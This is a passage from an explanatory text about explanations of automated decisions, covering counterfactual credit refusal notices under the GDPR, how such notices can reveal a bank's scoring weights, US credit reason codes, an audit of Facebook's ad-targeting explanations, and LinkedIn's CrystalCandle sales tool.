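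Some counterfactuals describe changes that a person can't make. The GDPR notice above begins with one, since the applicant can't go back and make the missed payments. The CJEU tied the right to an explanation to the right to contest a decision, and as Huang and Grote pointed out, contesting a decision can depend on facts that a person can't change, such as their age. Allowing only changes that a person can make would therefore defeat part of the law's purpose. A better notice would give one counterfactual for reapplying and another for checking the decision.

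Barocas and colleagues also note that counterfactual advice assumes a stable model. The applicant might spend two years raising their income to 60,000 and paying down debts, only to find that the bank had moved the pass mark to 55. The notice describes only what would have happened on the day of the refusal, but an applicant could easily take it for a promise about the future.

Useful counterfactuals can also reveal what the bank wants to keep secret. The notice gives two combinations that score exactly 50. One is an income of 40,000 with no missed payments and a debt ratio of 25 percent, and the other is an income of 60,000 with two missed payments and a debt ratio of 10 percent. An income of 48,000 with no missed payments and a debt ratio of 35 percent also scores exactly 50.

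Anyone who guesses that the bank uses a weighted sum can work out the relative weights. The second combination has 8,000 more income than the first, which makes up for a debt ratio 10 points higher, so each point of debt ratio lowers the score as much as losing 800 of income. The third has 20,000 more income than the first and a debt ratio 15 points lower, and those 15 points are equivalent to another 12,000 of income. Together these make up for two missed payments, so each missed payment lowers the score as much as losing 16,000 of income. The formula's weights give the same ratios, in thousands: 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 and 8 / 0.5 = 16.

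Three true sentences would reveal how the bank weighs all the factors it considers against each other. A real model with hundreds of inputs would be much harder to reconstruct, but many customers could pool their letters. A bank therefore has some reason to give few or vague counterfactuals. This better justifies letting an authority check which counterfactuals the bank gives than letting the bank refuse to answer.

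### Reason codes and credit reports

Most people who are refused credit in the United States receive something closer to the short notice. Widely used credit scores such as FICO's come with a few *reason codes*, numbers that each stand for a fixed phrase such as "serious delinquency". The lender can copy these phrases into its letter. This is the safest kind of template system because nobody rewrites the phrases for each applicant, but applicants typically aren't told how much each reason counted, what to aim for or how to improve.

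The letters also depend on accurate credit records. For a report to Congress in 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people check their credit reports with expert help and dispute any errors. About one in five had at least one report corrected, and 13 percent had a credit score change as a result. For 5 percent, the change put them in a different risk category, which could affect what they paid for a loan. A reason code won't reveal such an error, so the applicant has to ask for the report to find it.

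### "Why am I seeing this ad?"

An advertisement affects a person less than a refused loan does, but advertising is one of the few areas where millions of people can get an explanation with a click. On Facebook, a menu on each advertisement opens a panel headed "Why am I seeing this ad?", which lists some of the characteristics that the advertiser or Meta, Facebook's owner, used to choose the audience. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the main parameters that determine who sees each advertisement and, where possible, how to change them.

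Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) audited the panel in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*. They bought advertisements aimed at volunteers so that they could compare the real targeting with the explanation. They found that the explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. When they targeted people by several characteristics, the panel showed at most one, usually the one that applied to the most people. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive criterion by adding a very common one, which the panel would show instead.

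The rule for choosing what to display could hide the most informative fact even when each statement was true, much as a bank's choice of comparison could. In 2023 Meta added information about how people's activity feeds into the machine learning models that select ads. The audit predates that change, so it can't show whether the panel has become more complete.

### Reasons for LinkedIn's sales staff

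LinkedIn built CrystalCandle because its salespeople didn't trust a model's predictions about which customers were likely to buy more or cancel. No law required the company to explain them. The system, which Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad describe in *CrystalCandle* (2021), computes which inputs mattered most to a prediction, groups related inputs so that the same fact doesn't appear several times, and fills in templates. A salesperson might read that a customer is likely to spend more because its job postings have risen sharply in the past month.

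In *Unlocking Sales Growth* (2023), Jena, Yang and Tan report a controlled trial of a LinkedIn tool that ranks customers and explains each ranking. The tool raised the value of renewed contracts by 8.08 percent. This figure is for the tool as a whole, so the rankings may account for most of the increase.

Higher sales are also much easier to measure than a fair hearing. LinkedIn can count renewed contracts and drop explanations that don't help. A bank that sends refusal letters has no comparable figure unless it tracks how many applicants find an error, contest the decision or succeed the next time.
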